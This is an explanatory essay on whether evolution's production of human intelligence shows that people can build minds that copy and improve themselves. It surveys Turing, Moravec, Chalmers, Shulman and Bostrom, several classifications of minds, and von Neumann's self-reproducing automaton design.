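# Does evolution's success without design show that people can build minds that copy and improve themselves?

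## What is the argument from evolution to artificial minds?

According to the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence, people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. Since people can design things, they should also need far less time. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, contrasts evolution, which is slow, random and erratic, with people, who have intelligence and a plan.

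Intelligence here refers to what a system does, so human-level AI is a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not it has an inner life. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines intelligence similarly in *The Singularity*, reasoning that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious. Some writers who use the argument also expect machines to copy themselves or design better successors, but evolution's example is less directly relevant to those hopes.

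### Selection and design

Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, and the cubs tend to have long legs too. Over many generations long legs spread through the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives three conditions for such a cycle, none of which involves a goal. The biologist Richard Lewontin set them out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these traits. Critics have found populations that meet the conditions but do not evolve, because selection holds them at an equilibrium, so the conditions are more a guide than a strict definition.

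The differences begin with mutation, a random change in the hereditary material. Ayala (2007), in *Darwin's Greatest Discovery*, describes evolution as a two-step process in which mutation supplies variation, and selection then makes useful variants more common and removes harmful ones. More than 200 species of insects and rodents have become resistant to DDT, warfarin and other pesticides that their ancestors had never encountered. A few individuals happened to carry mutations that let them survive, and their descendants came to dominate the population.

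Small steps can add up to something very improbable. If one bacterium in a million has a mutation that makes it resistant to a given antibiotic, only one in a quintillion (10¹⁸) has mutations that make it resistant to three, which is why doctors treat some infections with several drugs at once. If the drugs are given one after another, each step requires only a one-in-a-million mutation, and the survivors multiply before the next. The eye is the classic example. Limpets have a few pigmented cells with nerve fibres attached. Slit-shell molluscs have a cup of such cells, which gives them some sense of where light comes from. *Nautilus* has a nearly closed cup with a pinhole, *Murex* snails have a primitive lens, and octopuses have an eye as complex as the human one. Each of these eyes is useful to its owner, as it must be, because selection cannot favour a half-built organ for what it will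 become.

In blind variation and selection, changes arise regardless of whether they will help, and those that work survive and multiply. A designer has a goal in mind, foresees the effects of a change and chooses the change for that reason. Ayala makes the same distinction between an engineer, who begins with an idea of what the product should do and picks materials to suit, and natural selection, which follows no plan and does not anticipate future environments. Perhaps more than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived have died out. Selection also does not lead steadily towards complexity, let alone intelligence. Bacteria have existed for about 3.5 billion years, and modern ones appear no more complex than the ancient ones.

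*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) argues that much human invention, like evolution, proceeds by trial and error with no picture of the result, so inventors do not always fit the definition of a designer. One example is the violin. A study of 470 instruments traced the sound-holes from simple circles on medieval fiddles to the f-shape of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The changes were so gradual that accidental copying errors, plus a preference for louder instruments, could account for them. Another example is the Post-it note, which took two 3M employees twelve years to develop, starting from an adhesive that seemed useless. If Wasserman is right, the difference between designers and selection is partly one of degree. This would not defeat the evolutionary argument, since a tinkerer who varies and selects blindly is at least doing what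 evolution did, usually with a shorter wait between trials. But the argument would then depend on speed for much of the support that its defenders usually draw from foresight.

### From Turing's child machine to Moravec's timetable

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) turned to evolution because he wanted a faster way to program a computer. The computer had to answer written questions so well that an interrogator would often mistake it for a person, and he guessed that this would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

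Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. The first child machine was unlikely to be right, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing pointed out that this cycle resembles evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

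Turing hoped that the process would be "more expeditious than evolution" for two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent experimenter can judge them sooner. The experimenter can also trace a weakness to its cause and think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Turing still recommended a random element in the learning machine, because a random search needs no record of what it has already tried and works well enough when many different solutions would satisfy the teacher.

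Turing offered evolution as a method for engineers to follow, but he did not argue that they will succeed because evolution did. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His plan also relied on a guess that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If evolution in fact built a great deal of mechanism into the brain before birth, the experimenter has much more to find.

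In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used the comparison as evidence. He argued that if a device is too difficult for human technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature either, so matching something that has evolved cannot be "an impossibly difficult task".

Moravec based this on how much work design takes. To find the best assembly of many parts, a searcher usually has to examine a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designing subassemblies first and then combining them takes far less work, because the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and in proportion to the number of stages. With twenty parts and ten options for each, a search through every combination would cover 10²⁰ candidates, while a search in four separate stages of five parts would cover 4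 × 10⁵, plus some planning. The staged product is less efficient than the ideal one, but a searcher can actually find it. Evolution worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and engineers do too.

The reasoning makes it plausible that a practical route to intelligence exists. It is less clear who could follow such a route, since evolution had a planet and billions of years. Building intelligence may be possible but still beyond anyone now alive.

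Moravec's favourite comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and people then surpassed the animals within decades. People had failed until then because their engines had too little power for their weight. Moravec thought AI had the same problem, because the computers of his day were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He expected that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

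Two years later, Moravec (1978) gave a date for the result in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He divided the history of animal intelligence into three steps of about 300 million years each and compared it with the history of electronics.

| Evolution | Technology |
|---|---|
| The neuron | Electronic switching, by 1920 |
| Worms, about 300 million years later | Electronic computers, by 1950 |
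| Simple vertebrates, a similar period later | Semi-intelligent machines, by 1980 |
| Humans, 300 million years after that | Truly smart machines, by 2010 |

On this reckoning, technology covers in thirty years what took evolution 300 million, which makes it ten million times as fast. But Moravec chose which machine to pair with which animal, and he gave no reason why the ratio should hold for another step. In 2010, the date Moravec had projected, Chalmers judged that the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". The missed date doesn't refute Moravec's principle about evolved things, but it is evidence against using the fossil record to predict when technology will reach each stage.

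### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers gave the argument the form that philosophers now usually discuss:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, a much longer timeframe than Moravec's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The conclusion is therefore about what people will do if they have the ability and nothing stops them from using it.

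The opening premise is about history, and most biologists would readily accept it. The argument depends mainly on the conditional premise, which is about engineering. Chalmers supports it by observing that human intelligence exists, so such intelligence is attainable, and that evolution attained it with no prior intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should be able to attain it much faster.

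An opponent might accept the historical premise, that evolution produced human-level intelligence, but reject the engineering premise, arguing that evolution had help that engineers will lack. Chalmers therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution had special help must then deny the historical premise, and the engineering premise becomes easier to accept.

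There are several ways to deny the stronger historical premise. A Cartesian dualist holds that some aspects of the mind are nonphysical and yet affect what the brain does. If people can neither create nor imitate such processes, human-level AI may be impossible, even if selection shaped the rest of the body. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. Others believe that a higher intelligence intervened in evolution. On that view, human minds were designed by something far more capable than any engineer, so their origin doesn't show what an unguided process can do. The premise would also be false if human minds arose through extraordinary luck, which counts as a miracle in the relevant sense.

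The argument can survive even if the brain is not a computer. Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and a digital computer is only one kind. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, argues that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Even if he is right, engineers could perhaps build devices that use these processes too, provided they are part of nature. To block the argument, a critic would also have to argue that people could never reproduce the processes artificially, which is a much stronger claim.

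Even if evolution was mechanical and free of miracles, its history might have been too long and intricate for anyone to duplicate. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a worry of this kind, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, concedes that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a single brain does. He answers that engineers need only some process that also produces an intelligent system, and that this process may take a quite different route from evolution's. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that such a route is within reach. Because of this worry and the worry about luck, he gives the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and rests his main case on brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes.

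### Two versions of the engineering premise

Chalmers's engineering premise does not specify how people would build an artificial mind. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of the argument, one in which engineers repeat evolution's method and one in which they only take its success as evidence that such a mind can be built.

Both versions begin with the claim that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain the term with two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path connects them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops human-level intelligence. We can't tell which scenario is ours just from the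 fact that humans evolved, because in either one, the only evolved beings who can ask the question live on planets where evolution succeeded. This is called an observation selection effect.

The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution's success to estimate how hard it is to design intelligence. If a blind process could find a design without great difficulty, then the task is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably accomplish it before too long. Moravec's principle about evolved things is an early example. The step from evolution to engineers is the doubtful one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it needs evidence about engineers' skill, which evolution cannot provide. The argument is also unnecessary for anyone who already believes that programmers will soon solve even the problems that would defeat blind selection. It is therefore useful mainly to people who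 think engineers are skilled enough to repeat what evolution has done, but who would hesitate to predict that they could solve a problem that nothing had ever solved.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on engineers' ingenuity and more on computing power. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes many variants of a candidate solution, tests them, and breeds the next generation from the best. If computers become fast enough to perform as much selection on a human timescale as natural selection performed over our whole ancestry, then running such programs should yield results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that enough computing power will be available. A straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even after another century of growth at the historical pace, and they could find no good basis for estimating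 how much computation a cleverer search would save. Without such an estimate, they write, a defender of the argument has to fall back on problem difficulty.

Turing's child machine fits neither version neatly. It keeps evolution's cycle of change and testing, but a person directs both. If that person is skilled, the process could take far less computation than rerunning evolution.

### Possibility, feasibility and self-improvement

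People use the evolutionary argument to support conclusions of very different strength.

The most modest conclusion is that artificial minds are physically possible. If human brains are machines in Chalmers's broad sense, then lawful arrangements of matter can think, and it would be strange if only arrangements that grew from an embryo could. This holds even if evolution produced human minds by luck, just as a winning ticket proves that a lottery could be won whatever the odds were. Evolution hardly matters to this conclusion, because the existence of human beings would be nearly as good a proof if we knew nothing about how they arose.

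The claim that people can make such minds in a reasonable time, whether Moravec's few decades or Chalmers's few centuries, is bolder than the claim that they can make them at all. It depends on how probable evolution's outcome was, how much searching it took, and how well engineers search compared with natural selection. Moravec's flight analogy shows the difference between the two claims. People could always see from birds that heavy things can fly, but there was no aeroplane until someone had a good enough engine.

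A bolder claim is that the minds people make can go on to improve themselves. Moravec expected something like this. He noted that engineers already used computers to design computers, thought these aids would get better as the machines got smarter, and imagined robot factories on the Moon making more robots. Chalmers reaches the result by adding two premises rather than deriving it from evolution. His extension premise takes AI past the human level, and his amplification premise takes it far past. This caution seems right, because a machine can surpass its natural counterpart without being able to design a better machine, as aeroplanes did with birds. Evolution's record of producing minds does not obviously include one that remade itself.

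To get from the origin of human intelligence all the way to self-improving machines, the argument needs five assumptions:

1. The process that produced human intelligence was mechanical, with no nonphysical or supernatural help, and involved nothing that people are unable to reproduce. If this is false, even the possibility of artificial minds is in doubt.
2. Evolution did not need extreme luck. If it did, artificial minds remain possible, but evolution's success is no sign that they are within easy reach.
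3. Engineers can match the amount of searching that evolution did, or find a way to avoid most of it.
4. A designer is at least as able as blind selection when the task is to find a design for a mind.
5. What holds for making a mind also holds for a mind that improves itself. Someone could grant everything else on this list and still reject this step.

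## How have minds been classified by their power to make and improve minds?

Several writers have sorted minds by how they arise, how they improve and whether they can make other minds. Their schemes help separate the kinds of mind-making that evolution's success supports from those that need other evidence.

### Kelly's five types

The technology writer Kevin Kelly listed five types of mind in a 2008 blog post, The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*:

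1. A mind that can imagine or recognise a greater mind.
2. A mind that can imagine a greater mind but cannot design it.
3. A designing mind, which can design a greater mind.
4. A cascading mind, which makes a greater mind that makes a greater one in turn, and so on.
5. A platform builder, which cannot design a greater mind but can create a platform on which one emerges.

Kelly added the platform builder after talking with the writer George Dyson. Such a mind doesn't know how to make even its own equal, but it can set up conditions in which a new mind evolves. They thought this was already happening with the web and Google, where a "rather dimwitted" intelligence was growing without an overall designer. The web has since contributed to artificial minds in another way, by supplying text that people post there for engineers to train language models on.

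People can imagine greater minds, but Kelly thinks nobody knows whether we can design them. We assume that neither ants nor chimpanzees can make minds smarter than their own. Making a smarter mind may require a minimum level of intelligence, but we don't know what that level is or whether we have reached it.

Having more intelligence and foresight than evolution is evidently not enough to build a mind. Chimpanzees have more intelligence than evolution, which has none, but nobody expects them to build an artificial chimpanzee. This is a problem for Chalmers's engineering premise, which relies on people having the intelligence and forethought that evolution lacked.

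In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) responds to Noam Chomsky and others, who argue that every species has topics it cannot grasp, as spiders cannot contemplate fishing, and that humans are unlikely to be an exception. Dennett calls this a "pseudo-biological argument". Language lets each human brain draw on the work of all the others, so comparing a single human brain with a single animal brain leaves out most of what makes people capable. This weakens the analogy with chimpanzees, but it doesn't show that people, even together, have passed Kelly's threshold.

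Kelly also doubts that one success guarantees the next. If levels of intelligence are like unevenly spaced rungs on a ladder, a line of minds could climb four rungs, each mind making a smarter one, and then find the gap to the fifth too wide.

Kelly thinks intelligence grows in many dimensions, so he prefers to picture minds on a rugged fitness landscape. This is a map of all possible designs in which height shows how well each design works and each hill is a different type of mind. A mind can perfect itself until it gets stuck at the top of a low hill. This is a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, though better designs exist elsewhere. Another mind might be less perfect of its type but nimble enough to cross to a higher hill.

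A mind that is stuck on the ladder needs more intelligence, but one that is stuck on the landscape may need a different type, because more of the type it has might not help. Kelly has no evidence about how rugged the real landscape is. He writes that we are "totally ignorant" of it and have not even mapped the intelligence of animals. His picture is a good reason not to assume the path is smooth, but it is not evidence that the path is blocked.

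### Sorting minds by origin

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a program, which can be written as a string of binary digits and therefore as a whole number. He sorts designs for minds by origin into those copied from an existing mind, those that evolved naturally or in a computer, and those that someone designed to have particular properties. He also allows for the unlikely case of a Boltzmann brain, a complete mind that forms when particles come together by chance.

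The classes overlap because a mind and its design can have different origins. If someone scanned a human brain and ran it as software, the result would be a copy, but its design would still have evolved.

Yampolskiy argues that minds cannot really be cloned, because two copies immediately start to have different experiences and soon differ as much as identical twins do. This conclusion depends on a very strict standard, by which learning a single fact turns a mind into a different one, so nobody keeps the same mind for a whole day. For the evolutionary argument, it matters more whether a copy has the same abilities, which it can have without the same memories.

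Yampolskiy also describes a class of self-improving minds, which examine their own design and find better algorithms, knowledge or bodies. He thinks such a mind will very likely find many improvements at first and fewer with each generation. He gives no data for this, and whether improvement continues or stalls is an open question.

Recognising a mind is also difficult. Every program corresponds to a number, so a computer could eventually list all minds by counting upwards from 42, if it could check whether each number encodes a mind. But Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a non-trivial property of this kind. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on each check, so that it always finishes, but it could then miss a mind that took longer to show what it could do. Natural selection could produce minds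 without a way to recognise them, because it only required some organisms to leave more offspring than others.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, distinguishes replicated things from designed ones. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that we can copy replicated things without really understanding them, as parents do when they make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. He said that we do understand designed things, so we can change them in different ways and at different speeds. Sutton considers the arrival of designed intelligence the universe's fourth great stage, after dust, stars and life. He expects AIs to design further AIs, perhaps with no replication at all.

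Sutton has held this view for years. In his slides for an earlier talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, he divides history into an Age of Replicators, beginning 3.7 billion years ago, and an Age of Design. He used the second phrase again in the title of a 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, and in *The future of AI* (2026) he still presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development.

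Sutton's categories overlap, because a thing can be both replicated and designed. A program is designed, yet anyone with access to it can copy it far more exactly than an animal copies itself. In the interview, Sutton and Patel had just been discussing security in an age of "digital spawning". Sutton seems to be distinguishing things by whether their makers understand them.

Sutton's contrast between parents and the makers of AI is less clear than it looks, because his own slides distinguish two ways of making AI. In "design", people use their ideas about how intelligence works to build a system. In "meta-design", they supply only general principles and algorithms, and computation and data determine the rest. Sutton argues that design is more appealing in the short run, but that meta-design has worked better in the long run. His examples are chess, Go, language processing and the recognition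 of objects in images. In each, researchers expected human ideas to matter most, but large-scale search or learning from data did better. If he is right, the makers of the most successful artificial minds may understand the training method much better than the result, which would make them more like parents than his contrast suggests.

### Sorting minds by how they improve

Dennett sorts creatures by how their behaviour improves. He imagines a tower in which each floor has its own way of generating options and testing them. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, have designs fixed at birth, so the options are whole organisms and the test is survival. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, try out actions during their lives and repeat those that bring a reward. This works well unless an early mistake kills them.

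Popperian creatures test actions in their heads before trying them. Dennett names them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that this ability lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". Such testing requires an inner environment that holds a good deal of information about the outer one. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have designed, including words. A pair of scissors, for example, makes its user more capable because its designer has already done some of the thinking.

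On this account, foresight is a form of trial and error done in the head, where mistakes do little harm. This fits Wasserman's suggestion that designers and natural selection differ partly in degree. It also means that natural selection has already produced designers, though it took billions of years.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, doubts that a tower is the right picture. He points out that Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food by noticing that one event predicts another, without trying anything out. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn in this way, and such learning probably evolved before learning by reward. If so, the first storey that evolution added to the tower was not a form of selection.

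Above the Skinnerian level, a network of separate abilities replaces the storeys. Bees can learn to pick the larger of two objects and can find their way home after researchers move them, but they may lack a rich notion of cause. New Caledonian crows, known for using tools, failed a test that two-year-old children passed. The test required them to see that they could themselves cause an effect they had only observed.

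Godfrey-Smith also finds that Dennett is inconsistent about what makes an animal a Popperian creature. Dennett sometimes counts fish, because information from their surroundings filters which actions they try. Godfrey-Smith objects that Pavlovian learning would be enough to meet so low a standard. A stricter test is whether the animal can work out the consequences of an action without performing it. People pass this test, but it is not clear that any other animal does.

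Dennett has conceded part of this. He called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" from the start, and in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) he describes his four creatures as "just cartoons or caricatures" and admits that he said too little about how one kind could evolve into the next. He now allows for creatures in between. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid the taste from then on, as if it had a model of the danger, but an experimenter can easily fool it. The history of animal minds therefore gives engineers no sequence of stages to follow and no assurance that there is a level above ours.

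Some writers have added a further level to the classification. In *Walterian Creatures* (2007), the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed artificial "Walterian" creatures, named after the robot builder W. Grey Walter. He imagines a robot on an unfamiliar planet that evolves new designs for its body in simulation and then rebuilds itself to match, adapting within its own lifetime. These robots could also download skills from one another. No such robot exists, but the example shows that a mind with little skill at design could still improve itself if it could run blind selection fast enough.

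The physicist Max Tegmark sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. He defines life as a process that can replicate and keep its complexity, which leaves room for machines. Tegmark, in *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, describes three stages:

- Life 1.0 evolves both its hardware and its software. A bacterium swims towards sugar by following a rule in its DNA, and it never learns a better one.
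- Life 2.0 evolves its hardware but designs much of its software. A person's synapses can store about 100 terabytes and their DNA about one gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows has to come from learning.
- Life 3.0 would design its hardware too.

Tegmark accepts that the boundaries are fuzzy. Mice, which can't pass on much of what they learn, might be Life 1.1, and people with pacemakers might be Life 2.1.

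Tegmark uses "design" very loosely. His "software" includes the ability to walk and to recognise friends, which nobody designs. A commenter on On Memetics' *Max Tegmark's evolutionary classification scheme* (2017) similarly argues that most culture built up from billions of small contributions that were subject to selection. The post itself criticises the numbering for ignoring existing research on the major transitions in evolution. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Tegmark defines Life 3.0 by its control over hardware and then writes mainly about AI that redesigns its software. Today's AI models also have no obvious number, since people designed both their chips and their training method.

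### Greater at what?

These schemes make it tempting to rank minds from lower to higher, and "greater mind" has no clear meaning without such a ranking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence needs a vertical axis to plot it on, and that if intelligences have no single ordering, whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

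The classifications Yampolskiy surveys show how hard it is to rank minds on a single scale. J. Storrs Hall ranks AI from "hypohuman" to "hyperhuman", but adds a separate class, "allohuman", for minds that are as capable as ours but in different areas. Ivan Havel gives each ability its own axis. Kelly also rejects a single scale, although his five types seem to rely on one. In an earlier post, The Technium's *A Taxonomy of Minds*, he assumed that a mind that is stronger in some areas must be weaker in others. His more recent *Three Modes of Cognition* divides human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. He credits language models with the first and thinks researchers have yet to identify all the basic elements of intelligence.

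Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a greater mind than any of its builders at chess but could do almost nothing else. Whether its builders count as having designed a greater mind therefore depends on which abilities are compared. For self-improvement, the ability that matters is skill at making minds, because a successor that is better only at other things cannot continue the process.

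Even when we know which ability to look for, it is hard to tell which type a mind belongs to. You can't identify a cascading mind by examining it, because whether it is one depends on what its successors go on to do. Kelly's remark about chimpanzees shows that he means a mind must use its intelligence to make its successor. Without that condition, his description would also fit our ape ancestors, who produced slightly greater minds, which produced greater ones, just by having children.

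### Copying and improving

Each case is clearer if we ask about copying and improvement separately. The table includes human culture, which is not a mind in the usual sense, because so much of what improves human minds comes from it.

| | What copies it | What improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | The bacterium, by copying its DNA and dividing | Blind variation and selection over generations |
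| Human | Two parents, who pass on genes but not what they have learned | Selection over generations, and learning within a lifetime |
| Human culture | People, who imitate, teach and write | Trial and error by many people, with some deliberate design |
| Current AI model | Its operators, who copy a file | Engineers, who design a training process that adjusts the model |
| Hypothetical recursive self-improver | The system itself | The system itself, by design or by running its own selection |

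A system that can copy itself cannot necessarily improve itself, or vice versa. A bacterium copies itself without help but does nothing to improve its own design. An AI model's operators can copy it exactly, including everything it learned in training, which no parent can do for a child. But people direct both its copying and its improvement, even when they use existing models to help build new ones.

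In living things, copying and improvement are closely connected. A species that copied its DNA perfectly would eventually stop evolving for lack of mutations. Engineers can separate the two by keeping an exact copy of a model that works while they experiment on another. Even copying without improvement is an achievement. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a certain complexity could only make machines simpler than themselves.

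Of the things that already exist, human culture comes closest to recursive self-improvement. Tegmark notes that human DNA has changed little in fifty thousand years, while the information in our brains, books and computers has grown enormously. Inventions such as writing also made later inventions easier. But human brains have stayed much the same throughout, so we can learn little from culture about what happens when a mind can redesign the equipment it thinks with.

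### Which type evolution supports

Evolution is not on Kelly's list of minds because it is a process. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, classes it as an optimisation process but not a mind, because it "creates complex functional machinery without mindfulness". Its success shows that minds can emerge without anyone imagining or designing them. Of the entries on Kelly's list, this most directly supports the platform builder. If people could create conditions similar enough to those in which our ancestors evolved, a mind might emerge even if nobody knew how to design one.

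Nobody set up the conditions for natural selection on Earth, so its success doesn't show that anyone could set them up again, or how long the wait would be. Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same problem. Kelly's platform builder also has to produce a mind greater than itself. The human mind is the best we know evolution to have produced, so people would need a platform that could produce a better mind than evolution is known to have produced. This requires the further assumption that better minds are possible, which is modest, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop at the best one.

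Platform building may be more than a fallback. It is close to Sutton's meta-design, although a meta-designer understands the principles of learning and Kelly's platform builder might not. If meta-design works best in the long run, people may make greater minds without becoming designing minds in the strict sense. Kelly adds that later generations could use the same method, so a mind that could not design its successor might still build a system in which one emerged.

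The conclusion that people can design minds needs the further premise that a designer can do at least as well as blind selection at this task. Evolution produced creatures that design things, but it did not favour our ancestors for their skill at designing minds. If we have that skill, it is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other uses. Such by-products can be powerful, as higher mathematics shows, but we can't infer from our origins that we have this one.

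The argument for a cascading mind needs an even stronger premise, that each new mind will be good enough at making minds to produce the next. Animals meet this condition by reproducing, because offspring normally inherit the ability to have offspring. Designers do not pass their skill on to their products in the same way. Deep Blue, for example, could not have designed another chess computer.

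## What does a machine need in order to copy itself without loss?

Machine tools are usually more complicated than the things they make. John von Neumann suggested why in a 1949 lecture, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it, so it should always be the more complicated of the two. If so, each generation of machines that built other machines would be simpler than the last, until one could build nothing. Organisms are a counterexample, because their offspring are as complicated as they are, and some of their distant descendants are far more complicated.

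Von Neumann thought that both observations were right, on opposite sides of a threshold of complication. Machines below it can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or superiors. He used the number of parts as a crude measure of complication, by which he meant how difficult a machine's operations are. He had no good estimate of the threshold, but guessed that it would be in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

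### Von Neumann's design

To show that a machine could cross the threshold, von Neumann imagined one floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. A 1948 version had eight kinds of part, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut other parts, and switches that handle signals. The parts had to be simpler than whole organisms, which would leave nothing to explain, but larger than atoms, which would leave the designer stuck on problems of chemistry.

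The machine carries a chain of girders that holds a description in binary code. A side piece at a joint stands for one, and a bare joint stands for zero. Three components work with this chain:

- The constructor, A, follows the description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any description and turns it into two copies.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off.

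Von Neumann writes φ(X) for the description of a machine X. If someone supplies φ(X), three things happen:

1. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(X).
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one copy.
3. C ties the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The product is X with its own description attached. Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. A machine that starts with its own description makes another machine with the same description:

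(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The parent has given away its only description, so it can't reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, notes that the parent could keep a copy if the copier made three instead of two.

Von Neumann's machine uses the chain in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, which cover only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates it link by link without interpreting it. Because the chain is copied directly, it does not have to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on without end. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin compare the machine to a Lego kit with an instruction manual that is also made of Lego. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* call the two uses translating and copying,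 which cells also do with DNA.

The argument isn't circular either, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any X before substituting A + B + C for X.

### How offspring can become more complicated

Suppose that the description also covers some further machine, D, which does a job other than reproduction. A parent without D can then have offspring with D:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

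The offspring has all of its parent's working parts and more. But von Neumann accepted that a description is as complicated as the thing it describes, so the description inside the parent already contained the extra complication. The design shows how a machine can turn a description into working parts without loss. Anything new has to enter through a change in the description. A random change is enough, and its effect depends on where it falls.

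| Where a random change falls | Usual result |
|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | The machine fails to reproduce properly |
| In the description of A, B or C | The machine has offspring, but they are sterile |
| In the description of D | The offspring have an altered D and pass it on |

Changes of the last kind allow evolution. Von Neumann made them part of his definition of self-reproduction, because otherwise a growing crystal would count. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, thought biological evolution could continue indefinitely because organisms can modify and extend their genetic instructions without redesigning their basic biochemistry as they become more complex.

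Von Neumann's result shows that no law of logic forces machines to build only simpler machines, and that random changes can lead from simple self-reproducing machines to complicated ones. It doesn't show that a population of such machines would become more complicated. For that, enough of the changes to D would have to be useful, and machines with a better D would have to leave more offspring, but von Neumann gives no reason in the lecture to expect either.

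It also doesn't explain how the first such machine could arise. Von Neumann called the existence of organisms "a miracle of the first magnitude", and reproduction makes it less mysterious only once there is one organism to start from. In *The Next Evolution*, another chapter of their book, Taylor and Dorin add that his architecture didn't evolve from simpler ones through natural selection, so we can't be sure that it would be robust or evolve well.

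The lecture also leaves out fuel and repair. Von Neumann later began a more detailed version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and Burks completed the design. One machine with its description would fill about 200,000 squares, and according to Taylor and Dorin, nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

The result removes one objection to the evolutionary argument, that nothing can make a thing as complicated as itself. It helps less with engineering a mind. Von Neumann's constructor can build a machine more complicated than itself if it has the plans, but people would first have to find the plans for a mind.

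### A threshold with a proof

Von Neumann didn't define complication precisely or calculate his threshold. According to Menezes and Kabamba's *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008), nobody published a value for about sixty years. They wanted to find the smallest set of robots and materials that could found a robot colony in space, because every kilogram of payload adds another eighty kilograms to the launch mass.

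The theory replaces complexity with "generation rank". A machine has rank 0 if nothing it can make is a machine. It has rank 1 if it can make a machine of rank 0 but none of higher rank, and so on. Formally, M₀ is the set of all machines in a system, and Mᵢ₊₁ is the set of machines that can make at least one member of Mᵢ. Each set is contained in the one before. If the system has finitely many machines, the sets stop shrinking at some index ρ, and any machine in Mρ has full rank.

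For example, a workshop might contain a drill that makes only screws, a lathe that makes drills, a factory that makes lathes, and a robot that copies itself. The drill has rank 0, the lathe 1 and the factory 2. The robot belongs to every set, so it has full rank, which in this workshop is 3.

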